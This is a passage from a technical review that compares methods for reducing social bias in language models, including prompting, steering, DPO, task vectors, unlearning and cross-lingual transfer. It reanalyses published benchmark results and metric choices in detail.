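The adapter lost about 3 points of F1 on each model, and on BERT its gap was smaller than that of full fine-tuning. The prefix and prompt methods on GPT-2 scored barely better than guessing between two people, so their small gaps mean little.

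The larger problem is that Xie and Lukasiewicz trained the original models on WinoBias instead of the debiased ones. They wanted to know whether a debiased model forgets its debiasing when it learns a new task, but their results only compare ways of learning the task.

Parameter-efficient tuning saved modest amounts of memory and time at this model size. Full fine-tuning of BERT took about 19 GB of memory and 6 hours, compared with 12 to 17 GB and 4 to 5 hours for the parameter-efficient methods. For GPT-2, full fine-tuning took 18 GB and 7 hours, compared with 15 to 16 GB and 5 hours. The post-hoc corrections skip this training, but Self-Debias requires extra computation whenever the model runs.

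### Later reruns

In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) reran the older methods with a modified version of Meade and colleagues' code. They used seven models, including two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and gave every score a 95% confidence interval. With these intervals, the methods looked less clearly effective than they had in the earlier survey. For race and religion, no method improved SEAT significantly. However, they counted a change as significant only if the intervals of the original and debiased models did not overlap, which is a strict standard. A paired test on the same items would detect smaller changes.

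For gender, the new ranking contradicts the old one. Among the methods used alone, INLP ranked first and SentenceDebias second, while Self-Debias ranked slightly below CDA. Self-Debias ranked first for race and religion, but only on StereoSet, because it again could not be evaluated on SEAT.

Self-Debias also did much more damage than the results from the original four models had suggested. Across the seven models, it lowered the language modelling score by an average of 9.6 points for religion and almost the same for gender, but only 1.2 for race. In Meade and colleagues' gender results, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 had each lost less than 2 points. If those three behaved the same way in the rerun, the other four models must have lost an average of about 16 points. The small loss from Self-Debias would then be peculiar to the models on which its reputation is based.

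The difference between gender and race has held up better. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested SentenceDebias, INLP and CDA on BERT and on small models trained with little text and computing power. CDA reduced bias more for gender than for race, and INLP aimed at race lowered accuracy without reducing overall bias.

### One training signal and no trained output layer

Every trained method in Xie and Lukasiewicz's study learned from text rebalanced by CDA, with the ordinary language modelling objective. The adapters did worse than Self-Debias on religion, and either the adapters or the text could be the cause. Xie and Lukasiewicz note that other debiasing objectives could replace theirs, but leave this to later work. Han and colleagues' results show how much the text matters, since changing it alone moved GPT-2's race score on StereoSet by about 10 points with the same kind of adapter.

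Neither study includes a trained correction to the output probabilities. REFINE-LM did not appear until 2024, and Self-Debias, the only output correction they test, has no parameters to train. Self-Debias's success with race and religion is some evidence that correcting the output can compete with retraining. But Self-Debias relies on a second pass over the whole text, which REFINE-LM's layer lacks, so the results don't carry over to that layer. A fair comparison would train an adapter and an output layer on the same UnQover questions with the same reward, then test both on StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and questions that have a right answer.

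## Comparisons on larger open-weight models

Unlike BERT and GPT-2, chat models can follow an instruction to avoid stereotypes, so newer comparisons include prompting as well as training. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 compare debiasing methods on models with up to 70 billion parameters. They cover prompting, steering, adapters, model editing and several kinds of fine-tuning, but none includes a trained layer on the output probabilities like the one in REFINE-LM.

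### Eight methods, judged by their answers

*BiasFreeBench*, which Xu and colleagues released in 2025 and revised in 2026, uses BBQ's 15,678 ambiguous questions. The prompt names two people and asks the model to choose one, without offering "unknown" as an option.

The four prompting methods leave the model frozen. The first adds a warning about the type of bias to the question. The second shows the model its first answer and asks it to remove any bias. The third has the model rewrite the question to avoid bias, then answer the new version in a fresh session. The fourth asks the model to reason step by step about how to answer without stereotyping.

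Three of the four training methods (supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a task vector) use 8,497 StereoSet items as training data. In one item, "The physicist was getting ready to go to work" has one continuation about an older white man and another about a young woman. Xu and colleagues used LoRA for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and full fine-tuning for the task vector. The fourth method, Safe RLHF, is reinforcement learning with one model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harm.

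These are the Bias-Free Scores on BBQ (the percentage of answers that don't follow the stereotype) for four of the seven models:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 52.4 | 81.2 | 44.3 | 53.9 |
| Bias warning | 52.6 | 91.6 | 46.7 | 73.7 |
| Revised answer | 82.7 | 90.8 | 58.4 | 70.1 |
| Rewritten question | 95.5 | 92.1 | 80.7 | 85.5 |
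| Step-by-step reasoning | 82.8 | 92.6 | 87.2 | 61.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.1 | 81.2 | 44.4 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 85.9 | 43.4 | 60.8 |
| Task vector | 82.8 | 90.0 | 64.6 | 93.9 |
| Safe RLHF | 46.1 | 47.3 | 38.8 | 44.8 |

(For Mistral after supervised fine-tuning, the paper gives 81.17 in its main results and 41.17 in an appendix, so the training either did nothing or halved the score.)

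Xu and colleagues conclude that prompting generally works better than training. That is true on average, but the task vector matched step-by-step reasoning on Llama and beat every prompt on DeepSeek.

The task vector also reduced accuracy by far the most. Llama lost 22.6 points on BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, and fell from 94% to 60% on COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Guessing on COPA would give 50%. The other three models in the table lost 11 to 15 points on BoolQ and 13 to 34 on COPA. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO changed these scores by at most 2 points, and Safe RLHF by at most 3.

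Xu and colleagues did not run these tests on the prompting methods. A frozen model keeps its abilities when the prompt is absent, but its answers may differ when the prompt is present. A user who adds an instruction about bias to every question needs to know whether the model can still answer ordinary questions.

The training methods were also at a disadvantage. The prompts address bias in the question the model is answering, whereas the StereoSet items include no case where the correct answer is that the text doesn't say. Supervised fine-tuning on anti-stereotypical sentences even teaches the model to guess about the person instead.

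In a second test, the models replied to the last turn of 10,195 five-turn conversations from the FairMT-Bench benchmark. Step-by-step reasoning scored between 94 and 99 on all seven models, and the simple warning scored between 89 and 96. Rewriting the question, the best method for Llama on BBQ, raised Llama's score here only from 76.8 to 78.8. Xu and colleagues found that rewriting a long conversation sometimes changes its meaning. Rewriting also used 6.9 million tokens on BBQ with Llama, compared with 2.2 million for step-by-step reasoning and 1.2 million for the warning.

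### What the Bias-Free Score rewards

The Bias-Free Score treats "unknown" and the anti-stereotypical answer as equally good. A model that always answered "unknown" would score 100, and so would one that always chose the anti-stereotypical answer, although BBQ's original score would rate the second model as extremely biased in the opposite direction. A model that picked one of the two people at random would score about 50, close to Llama's starting score.

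Separating the two kinds of answer changes the picture. This is the breakdown for Llama, with the stereotyped share calculated as the remainder:

| Method | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | "Unknown" | Stereotyped share of answers that name a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 47.6% | 27.8% | 24.6% | 63% |
| Bias warning | 47.5% | 30.5% | 22.1% | 61% |
| Revised answer | 17.3% | 16.5% | 66.2% | 51% |
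| Rewritten question | 4.5% | 2.4% | 93.2% | 65% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 17.2% | 12.6% | 70.3% | 58% |
| DPO | 41.4% | 21.3% | 37.3% | 66% |
| Task vector | 17.2% | 10.4% | 72.4% | 62% |

(The table omits supervised fine-tuning because the published figures conflict. One set implies that "unknown" answers fell by half, another that they hardly changed.)

Most of the improvement comes from declining to name a person more often. When the model with the task vector did name a person, it chose the stereotype 62% of the time, almost the same as before. Revising the answer was the only method that brought that share close to 50%. However, these percentages may understate what each method did, because they come from different sets of questions and a model probably keeps naming people where its stereotype is strongest.

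Declining is the right response to an ambiguous question, so this is still an improvement. But a method can also make a model decline when the text gives the answer, and *BiasFreeBench* leaves out the disambiguated questions that would reveal this. Xu and colleagues argue that detailed information shifts a model's attention from its stereotypes to the facts. That is a good reason not to use those questions to measure bias, but they would still be useful for measuring accuracy.

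The Bias-Free Score can also make a method look worse than it is. After supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek's "unknown" answers fell from 17.8% to 0.9%, and its score dropped by nearly 8 points. But the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers, which BBQ's original score measures, narrowed slightly, from 9.9 to 8.3 points.

Xu and colleagues check their results with a version of the score that gives "unknown" half the weight and find that their main conclusions hold. The contrast between prompting and training remains, but DPO's 6-point gain for Llama disappears, with scores of 40.1 before training and 39.9 after.

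### Training on one kind of bias

StereoSet covers four kinds of bias, while the BBQ questions in *BiasFreeBench* cover nine categories, including age and disability, so Xu and colleagues could train on one kind of bias and test on others. DPO trained on only the gender items did about as well across the nine categories as DPO trained on all four kinds. Supervised fine-tuning generalised best when trained on all four.

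One suggestion is that the gender items are of higher quality and may implicitly cover other biases. Differences in training set size complicate the comparison, because StereoSet has 993 gender items, 3,923 on race and only 319 on religion. The effect is also small. DPO on the full set raised Llama's overall score by 6 points and lowered Qwen2.5's by 1, and almost all training runs on Qwen2.5 made it worse.

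A simpler explanation for Llama is that DPO may mostly make the model answer "unknown" more often. This would carry over to questions about age or disability even if the model had learned nothing about those stereotypes. A breakdown of the answers by category would settle this.

### Steering against LoRA on dialect

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* provides the most direct comparison between a correction to the hidden states and a tuned adapter, testing six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. It measures whether a model that reads the start of a post in African American English continues in the same dialect or switches to Standard American English. Because this test measures a preference about language, a model could continue the dialect perfectly and still associate its speakers with low-status jobs.

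The researchers used Gemini to translate 17,479 real tweets from African American English into Standard English. They used 1,200 sentences to choose four layers for steering, 7,000 pairs to compute the steering vectors, 1,000 pairs to choose the strength and 2,000 for the final test. They trained the LoRA baseline on continuations from the same 7,000 pairs, each written in the same dialect as its context.

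One measure is how often the model picks the African American English continuation after a context in that dialect. The other uses probabilities. If $a$ and $s$ are the same context in African American and Standard English, and $A$ and $S$ are the two continuations, the bias is the average over all pairs of

$$\log\frac{P(S \mid s)}{P(A \mid s)} + \log\frac{P(S \mid a)}{P(A \mid a)}$$

It is zero if the model favours African American English after $a$ as strongly as it favours Standard English after $s$. These are the results with 95% intervals:

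| Model | Matching choice after African American English (%): unmodified / LoRA / steering | Log-probability bias: unmodified / LoRA / steering |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 39.3 ± 2.1 / 45.1 ± 2.7 / 58.3 ± 2.1 | 60.6 ± 4.4 / 55.1 ± 4.2 / 48.2 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 14B | 32.6 ± 2.1 / 42.7 ± 2.8 / 56.9 ± 2.2 | 70.8 ± 5.1 / 64.9 ± 3.9 / 60.3 ± 4.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.5 ± 2.0 / 41.6 ± 3.2 / 50.1 ± 2.0 | 57.3 ± 4.2 / 53.0 ± 3.4 / 49.7 ± 3.7 |
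| Gemma 3 27B | 42.9 ± 2.2 / 51.8 ± 4.0 / 61.0 ± 2.0 | 89.3 ± 6.5 / 86.7 ± 5.5 / 82.9 ± 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 43.8 ± 2.2 / 50.9 ± 4.0 / 66.2 ± 1.7 | 68.9 ± 5.4 / 66.3 ± 5.1 / 60.8 ± 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3 ± 2.2 / 53.7 ± 4.1 / 65.4 ± 2.1 | 34.9 ± 2.6 / 31.6 ± 2.5 / 27.6 ± 2.2 |

Steering did better than LoRA on both measures for every model. Context-aware decoding, which gives the context more weight when the model picks the next word, raised the matching-choice score by 3 to 7 points but slightly worsened the log-probability bias. Four worked examples in the prompt raised the matching-choice score by 5 to 10 points and reduced the log-probability bias more than LoRA did on three of the six models.

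The size of steering's lead is less certain. On the matching choice, its intervals never overlap with LoRA's, but that measure is sensitive to where the researchers cut each post into a context and a continuation. A different cut raised unmodified Phi-4 from 40.1% to 60.1%, about as much as steering did. The paper therefore uses the log-probability bias as its main measure, on which the intervals for steering and LoRA overlap for all six models. Because both methods were tested on the same 2,000 pairs, an interval for the difference between them would be more informative.

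LoRA may also have received much less tuning than steering. The researchers chose the steering strength from six values and picked the layers by tracing which ones affect the dialect preference. They don't report LoRA's rank or learning rate, or any search over its settings. In an ablation that steered four random layers at the best strength, the log-probability bias was within 1.5 points of LoRA's on five of the six models. So most of steering's advantage seems to come from choosing the right layers, and a comparable search might have improved LoRA too.

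The side effects of steering were small for most models. Perplexity on Standard English rose by less than 5% for five models and by 19% for Phi-3. Accuracy on 500 MMLU questions and 200 grade-school maths problems changed by between −1.5 and +2.5 points, which is within sampling error. The LoRA models were not evaluated on these two tests.

Three native speakers on the research team also compared 200 pairs of continuations without knowing which model produced each one. They chose the steered text as the better match for the dialect in 73% of judgements and the unmodified text in 10%. There was no human comparison with LoRA.

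The most direct measure of unequal treatment is how often a model assigns the same sentiment to both dialect versions of a post. Phi-4's agreement rose from 0.74 to 0.86 with steering and to 0.78 with LoRA. The gains were smaller on some other models, and Llama 70B still labeled the two versions differently for about a third of the posts after steering.

### FairSteer and ten other baselines

*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) has the widest set of baselines, comparing its method with eleven others on three models. The method borrows exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one exercise, the model identifies a stereotype, explains why it may be wrong and replaces it with a fairer statement. The model can learn these steps through LoRA training or apply them to its own first answer in a second pass, which doubles the running time.

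These are results for two of the models. The unbiased value is 50 for CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet and 0 for BBQ:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: CrowS-Pairs / StereoSet / BBQ ambiguous / BBQ disambiguated | Qwen3.5 27B: same order |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 65.2 / 58.3 / 7.4 / 3.0 | 63.5 / 57.6 / 5.7 / 0.9 |
| FairSteer | 65.1 / 60.2 / 22.8 / 6.0 | 65.3 / 61.0 / 7.8 / 2.2 |
| Bi-directional Bias Attribution | 67.2 / 61.1 / 22.4 / 3.3 | 66.0 / 61.4 / 10.3 / 2.1 |
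| Causal-guided active learning | 65.3 / 59.9 / 2.1 / 6.9 | 67.4 / 60.9 / 1.2 / −1.0 |
| DPO | 63.2 / 15.5 / 0.6 / 35.5 | 64.6 / 54.3 / 1.5 / 33.8 |
| BiasEdit | 52.1 / 57.0 / 2.1 / 5.9 | 49.3 / 52.2 / −0.1 / 0.0 |
| Parameter-efficient tuning | 63.0 / 57.0 / 0.7 / 6.1 | 53.9 / 51.7 / 2.2 / 2.5 |
| Raj and colleagues, training only | 64.2 / 56.9 / 4.4 / 0.8 | 63.3 / 57.6 / 5.8 / 0.6 |
| Raj and colleagues, second pass only | 45.8 / 45.1 / 2.3 / 0.7 | 47.7 / 47.7 / 1.8 / 0.6 |

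On these figures, the inference-time baselines did worse than the trained ones. FairSteer, which steers only when a detector predicts a biased answer, tripled Llama's bias on ambiguous questions. In FairSteer's own paper, it cut Llama 3 8B's bias score from 13.62 to 1.46. The models and test set-ups differ, but the reversal suggests that something in the reimplementation didn't suit the new model. Raj and colleagues kept each baseline's published settings and changed only the model and batch size. A method like FairSteer, whose layer and detector depend on the model, may need more adjustment.

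The DPO baseline follows a paper about source bias, the tendency of search systems to rank AI-written text above human text, and the parameter-efficient baseline follows a paper on fine-grained classification. Neither paper's title concerns stereotypes about people, so the results are weak evidence about DPO or adapters trained to reduce stereotyping. On questions whose text gives the answer, both models in the table had almost no bias when unmodified and a bias of about 34 or 35 after DPO.

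The second pass worked much better than training on the same psychological exercises. On Llama 8B, it brought the CrowS-Pairs score 11.8 points closer to neutral (95% interval 7.9 to 15.3), while training alone brought it 0.7 points closer (−0.7 to 2.1). But the training was brief, with 480 examples and 90 updates, so longer training might still help.

A very low score in this comparison can also be a sign of failure. When Raj and colleagues put a worked example in the prompt, all three models scored exactly 0.000 on both kinds of BBQ question. A model that always gives the same answer would get that result, and the table doesn't list accuracy. On Llama 70B, BiasEdit's StereoSet score was 0. It seems more likely that the model was broken than that it always preferred the anti-stereotype, which is what the score literally means.

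The reasoning tests, which use science questions and a balanced version of COPA, support that reading. Raj and colleagues report that BiasEdit reached low bias on the two larger models only with much lower reasoning accuracy. With the second pass, accuracy stayed at or above that of the unmodified model, and their best results had an average bias of about 2% and 90% accuracy.

### BiasUnlearn against CDA and BiasEdit

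Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, introduced BiasUnlearn, a more stable form of unlearning. Its loss for a stereotyped text $y$ after a context $x$ is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ the original. With $\beta = 1$, the loss starts at 1.39, falls to 0.81 when the text is half as probable as before, and approaches zero as the probability vanishes. It therefore has a lower limit, which simple reversed training lacks. Two further terms train the model on anti-stereotypical sentences and penalise changes on unrelated text. If the stereotype score for one kind of bias drops below 50 during training, the program swaps the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences to push it back up.

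Liu and colleagues trained their LoRA weights on StereoSet's official test set and evaluated them on its development set. They report these results for the two larger models:

| Method | Mistral 7B: StereoSet score / change in language modelling score | Mistral 7B: CrowS-Pairs gender / race / religion | Llama 3 8B: StereoSet score / change in language modelling score | Llama 3 8B: CrowS-Pairs gender / race / religion |
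|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 65.2 / – | 63.0 / 54.7 / 69.5 | 67.7 / – | 60.3 / 59.1 / 74.3 |
| CDA | 47.6 / +4.3 | 58.8 / 54.1 / 71.4 | 55.2 / +1.7 | 40.1 / 55.4 / 51.4 |
| Self-Debias | 54.5 / −35.8 | 54.2 / 55.4 / 55.2 | 57.5 / −33.0 | 58.8 / 61.6 / 64.8 |
| BiasEdit | 45.9 / −26.1 | 51.5 / 41.5 / 46.7 | 45.2 / −13.6 | 46.0 / 50.0 / 55.9 |
| BiasUnlearn | 49.9 / −0.4 | 51.2 / 47.2 / 51.4 | 51.7 / −1.4 | 49.6 / 50.3 / 52.4 |

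(The paper prints each model's language modelling changes under the other model's name. The table swaps them back, because nearly all the icat scores come out right only that way.)

BiasEdit again harmed language ability, and it harmed the larger models more. Llama lost 13.6 points, close to the 10 to 13.4 that BiasEdit's own paper reports, but Mistral lost 26.1, far more than the earlier figures of 0 to 8.8. GPT-2 Medium and Large lost only about 3 points each.

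Self-Debias caused even larger losses, of 33 and 36 points. These are more consistent with Drechsel and Herbold's rerun of the older methods than with the small losses in the first comparisons on BERT and GPT-2.

CDA's results depended heavily on the benchmark. For Llama, the gender score was 69.1 on StereoSet, still clearly stereotyped, but 40.1 on CrowS-Pairs, well past neutral. For Mistral, the religion score was 45.4 on StereoSet and 71.4 on CrowS-Pairs. The CrowS-Pairs religion test has a margin of error of nearly 10 points, which is too small to explain the 26-point gap.

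Liu and colleagues use the term CDA for training on StereoSet's anti-stereotypical sentences, rather than for the usual word-swapping method. They chose these sentences to cover several kinds of bias at once. The training text closely resembles the test, which probably explains the rise in the language modelling score. Training on StereoSet may also explain the uneven results, since the two benchmarks define race differently and contain different stereotypes.

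BiasUnlearn had its own advantages. Its training adjusts directly to the stereotype score, the same measure used in the test. It swaps the data when the score reaches 50 and stops when every kind of bias is within 2 points of neutral. The stopping rule is noisy because Liu and colleagues check it on 50 items per kind, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points. For CrowS-Pairs they used a different checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at another stage of training), so no single version of the model achieved both sets of scores in the table.

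Liu and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B with DPO, and its stereotype score kept falling past 50, an overshoot that DPO's loss allows. With supervised fine-tuning, the score hardly fell below 50, but this is a weak baseline because they trained on equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

BiasUnlearn's correction can also be transferred between versions of a model. When Liu and colleagues added the LoRA weights they had trained on the base version of Llama 3 8B to its chat version, the chat model's stereotype score fell from 66.0 to 50.8. Its language modelling score dropped by 1.2 points, and its results on conversation and text classification changed little. A developer could train one correction and reuse it on several versions that share the same base.

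### Why the rankings differ

Prompting performs best in *BiasFreeBench*, steering in the dialect study, a second pass in *Debias It Yourself* and unlearning in the paper on BiasUnlearn. In the last three, the best method is the one the paper proposes. This can happen without bad faith, because researchers usually adjust their own method until it works and run the others with published or default settings, as with the steering layers and the FairSteer baseline. *BiasFreeBench* doesn't propose a new debiasing method, but its score favours methods that make a model decline to answer.

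Studies sometimes use the same name for different procedures. DPO refers to training on StereoSet pairs in *BiasFreeBench* but to a technique against source bias in *Debias It Yourself*. CDA uses anti-stereotypical sentences in the BiasUnlearn study and swapped Wikipedia text in the experiments by Xie and Lukasiewicz. Raj and colleagues use "Self-Debias" for a prompting technique by Gallegos and colleagues, not for the 2021 decoding method of the same name.

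Measured bias also depends on how the question is asked. Xu and colleagues and Raj and colleagues both tested the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on ambiguous BBQ questions. The breakdown of answers in Xu and colleagues' *BiasFreeBench* implies a starting bias of 19.8 on BBQ's original scale, while Raj and colleagues report 7.4. One likely reason is that the *BiasFreeBench* prompt tells the model to choose between two people. Under that instruction, a method that teaches the model to decline can improve the score much more.

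Some results hold up despite these differences. Strong changes to the weights, through task vectors or BiasEdit, reduced bias but badly damaged the model. The damage from BiasEdit appears in its own paper and in two later ones. Light supervised fine-tuning was fairly safe but changed little. Prompts that made a chat model reconsider its answer worked well in both studies that tried them, though neither measured how often the model then declined a question it could have answered.

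## Testing on unseen wordings, groups and tasks

Most of the comparisons so far tested a correction on questions much like the ones used to build it. Users will ask other questions, so a developer needs to know how far the correction carries. Suppose a developer has trained one on "John and Mary are sitting in a park. ___ is the good driver." Each row below changes one thing about that question, and the later rows depart further from the training material:

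| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Names | Carlos and Emily are sitting in a park. ___ is the good driver. |
| Situation | John and Mary are waiting for a train. ___ is the good driver. |
| Attribute | John and Mary are sitting in a park. ___ is the nurse. |
| Wording or answer format | John and Mary leave the park by car. Write a short story about the drive home. |
| Type of bias | A 25-year-old and a 75-year-old are sitting in a park. ___ is the good driver. |
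| Language | Jean et Marie sont assis dans un parc. ___ conduit bien. |
| Task, after further training | The developer fine-tunes the model to shortlist applicants for a driving job, and John and Mary send identical CVs. |

(The French version uses a verb because *conducteur*, a noun for "driver", is masculine and would give the answer away.)

REFINE-LM's gender test reaches the second row, with new names and situations but familiar occupations. The order of the rows is only approximate, because a correction that mostly teaches a model to decline, as DPO may have done in *BiasFreeBench*, could carry over to age or disability and still fail when the user asks for a story.

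### Positive and negative wording

BBQ asks both who is bad at maths and who is good at it, and its bias score combines the two. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, scored the two wordings separately on ambiguous questions. They define the framing disparity as

$$FD = \text{Bias}(\text{positive wording}) - \text{Bias}(\text{negative wording})$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, the disability score was 0.9 with positive wording and 13.1 with negative wording, so the combined score of 7.0 is far from both. Across eight models, negative wording produced about twice as much bias on average as positive wording. On another benchmark, which counts harmful replies to prompts about stereotypes, positive wording led to more harmful replies. Llama 3.1 8B gave them to 6.3% of the positive prompts and 3.2% of the negative ones. Lim and colleagues think models have more trouble recognising a stereotype when it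 sounds like a compliment.

Part of the disparity on BBQ may simply reflect a model's tendency to name the same group whatever the question. The stereotyped answer to "Who is bad at maths?" is the girl, and to "Who is good at maths?" it is the boy. A model that tends to name the girl both times will look biased on the first question and biased in the opposite direction on the second. Llama 3.2 3B shows this pattern for disability, with scores of 28.1 and −13.3 on the two wordings. Combining the wordings cancels the tendency, much as UnQover's negated questions do. But always naming the disabled person is also a fault, so both scores are useful.

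Lim and colleagues propose a prompting method, also called DeFrame, to correct this. The model answers the question, rephrases it with the opposite wording, writes a short guideline for answering both versions fairly, and revises its first answer. This takes four calls to the model instead of one. On BBQ, DeFrame reduced the bias score by 93% and the framing disparity by 92% on average.

Lim and colleagues also tested the steps separately. They report the combined bias and the disparity, from which the score for each wording follows. These are the gender results for Llama 3.1 8B:

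| Version | Positive wording | Negative wording | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2.8 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Revision only | −2.3 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Revision and guideline | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Full DeFrame | −0.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

Revision alone makes the combined score look almost perfect, but the gap between the wordings grows from 3.9 to 5.1 points. Full DeFrame has the least bias on positive questions, while the version without rephrasing has the least on negative ones. These differences are under a point and could be noise, so they are only weak evidence that rankings change with the prompt. There is clearer evidence from several older prompting methods, which did well on BBQ but sometimes increased bias on a set of yes-or-no decisions about people.

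All the methods in this comparison use prompts, so the comparison can't show whether a trained layer works better or worse on new wordings than retraining does. Its BBQ questions were all ambiguous, so a model could score well by declining to answer any of them.

### Groups outside the training data

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, fine-tuned models against gender and race bias and then tested them on nine kinds of bias. Their method, HEIMAT, builds sets of prompts that differ only in the person they describe. It then trains the model to make the same predictions for all of them. For $n$ prompts with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and average prediction $\bar p$, the loss is

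$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p)$$

Suppose the model predicts "nurse" and "doctor" with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 for a woman, and 0.2 and 0.8 for a man. The averages are 0.4 and 0.6, and the loss is about 0.086. The loss is zero only when the two predictions are identical.

These are the CrowS-Pairs scores for the seven kinds of bias that the training did not target:

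| Type of bias | BERT | ALBERT | TinyBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 59.9 → 54.1 | 60.5 → 63.4 | 68.0 → 41.3 |
| Nationality | 62.9 → 64.2 | 51.6 → 47.2 | 54.7 → 46.5 |
| Religion | 71.4 → 43.8 | 59.1 → 50.5 | 31.4 → 33.3 |
| Age | 55.2 → 63.2 | 66.5 → 55.2 | 58.6 → 46.0 |
| Sexual orientation | 67.9 → 45.2 | 75.0 → 71.4 | 47.6 → 65.5 |
| Physical appearance | 63.5 → 58.7 | 46.0 → 58.7 | 47.6 → 49.2 |
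| Disability | 61.7 → 58.3 | 86.7 → 75.0 | 56.7 → 48.3 |

Fifteen of the 21 scores moved closer to 50 and six moved away. Lan and colleagues conclude that different biases are probably linked inside a model, so reducing one partly reduces others. That may be right, but training that only weakened the model would also move scores towards 50. For these three models, they tested usefulness with GLUE after fine-tuning, which can hide such damage.

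The overall score of TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, fell from 58.16 to 46.22, past the neutral score of 50. With 1,508 pairs, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so the new lean against the stereotype is unlikely to be chance. Lan and colleagues treat the shift as expected and beneficial because the score ends up closer to 50. The largest overshoot in the table was on socioeconomic status, which they never trained on. Sexual orientation went from nearly neutral to 65.5, and a developer who checked only gender and race would have missed both changes.

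(HEIMAT's lead over other methods on BERT also needs caution, because the published comparison seems to mix the original CrowS-Pairs scoring with the revised version by Meade and colleagues.)

Other studies found more harm. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with DPO on BBQ's gender questions and tested them on nine attributes. They used McNemar's test, a paired test on the answers that changed. When they pooled all the questions, accuracy improved for most attributes, but on ambiguous questions it fell significantly for physical appearance in all three models. They also report declines on ambiguous questions for sexual orientation and disability.

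Since "unknown" is always correct on those questions, lower accuracy means the models named a person more often. Accuracy doesn't show which person they named, so the extra guesses may or may not follow the stereotype. In half the training questions, the correct answer was a person, which may have encouraged the models to guess on unfamiliar topics.

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, ran the broadest test of this kind. They applied four methods to ten models, targeting one bias at a time (gender, race, religion or profession), and measured all four biases with StereoSet. The icat score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of the 160 experiments. For the other three biases, it got significantly worse in 31.5% of the 480 measurements. Because icat combines bias with language ability, some of these declines may reflect lost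 language ability rather than increased stereotyping. The religion results are also noisy because they rest on only 78 items, giving the stereotype score a margin of error of about 11 points.

### Kinder personalities

Some developers hope that a model with a kinder personality will also be fairer. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) told three models to act as someone high or low in traits such as agreeableness and honesty. They measured the effect using BBQ, open-ended text and word associations.

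In the open-ended text, they measured tone separately from inequality between groups. If a model's average sentiment is 0.2 for one group and 0.4 for another, and a persona raises both by 0.3, the text is friendlier but the gap is still 0.2. The personas changed the tone, but the gap between groups changed significantly in only a small minority of 144 comparisons. With GPT-4o mini, high agreeableness narrowed the racial gap by 0.11, while several other personas widened the religious gap by up to about 0.10.

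Feng and colleagues' open-ended results suggest that personas rarely changed the gaps, a weaker claim than the redistribution they describe overall. At the usual 95% level, about seven of 144 comparisons would look significant by chance.

On BBQ, no persona reduced bias systematically, and a low-honesty persona raised Llama 3.1 8B's bias score to 100 on physical appearance and socioeconomic status. The category scores that Feng and colleagues quote are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 questions per category, so individual scores are imprecise. In the word-association test, all three models started close to the maximum bias, and most personas made no difference. The personas describe personality and don't mention stereotypes, so a direct instruction about fairness might still work better.

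### Another language

Transfer to another language can mean reusing a correction or rebuilding it. Lauscher and colleagues reused one with ADELE. Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, rebuilt four English methods for Maltese, a language whose verbs and adjectives change with grammatical gender. They tested two models, the Maltese-only BERTu and the multilingual mBERTu. All four methods retrain the weights, and these are the CrowS-Pairs scores:

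| Method | English BERT | BERTu | mBERTu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 60.50 | 55.40 | 51.20 |
| CDA | 55.60 | 49.19 | 48.83 |
| Dropout | 57.15 | 53.92 | 50.16 |
| GuiDebias | 53.08 | 55.46 | 53.31 |
| Auto-Debias | 54.05 | 52.78 | 54.56 |

GuiDebias, which fine-tunes on short sentences about men and women, was the best method in English but did not reduce bias in the Maltese model BERTu. Training on machine-translated sentences worsened BERTu's score to 57.84. CDA worked best in Maltese, even though swapping a noun often left a verb or adjective in the wrong gender. In a sample of 200 swapped sentences, 25.5% had grammatical errors. Galea and Borg leave the effect on other language tasks to later work, so it is unknown whether training on these sentences harms performance on those tasks.

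The table's scores also mix the effect on gender bias with side effects on other biases. English BERT's 60.50 is its overall CrowS-Pairs score, and only about a sixth of the pairs concern gender. mBERTu's score started so close to 50 that there was little to correct.

Lan and colleagues had a language model write new French prompts for HEIMAT instead of translating the English ones, which avoids most agreement errors. The overall score of the French model CamemBERT improved from 57.36 to 50.69, but its disability score worsened from 62.1 to 77.3.

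### What remains in the hidden states

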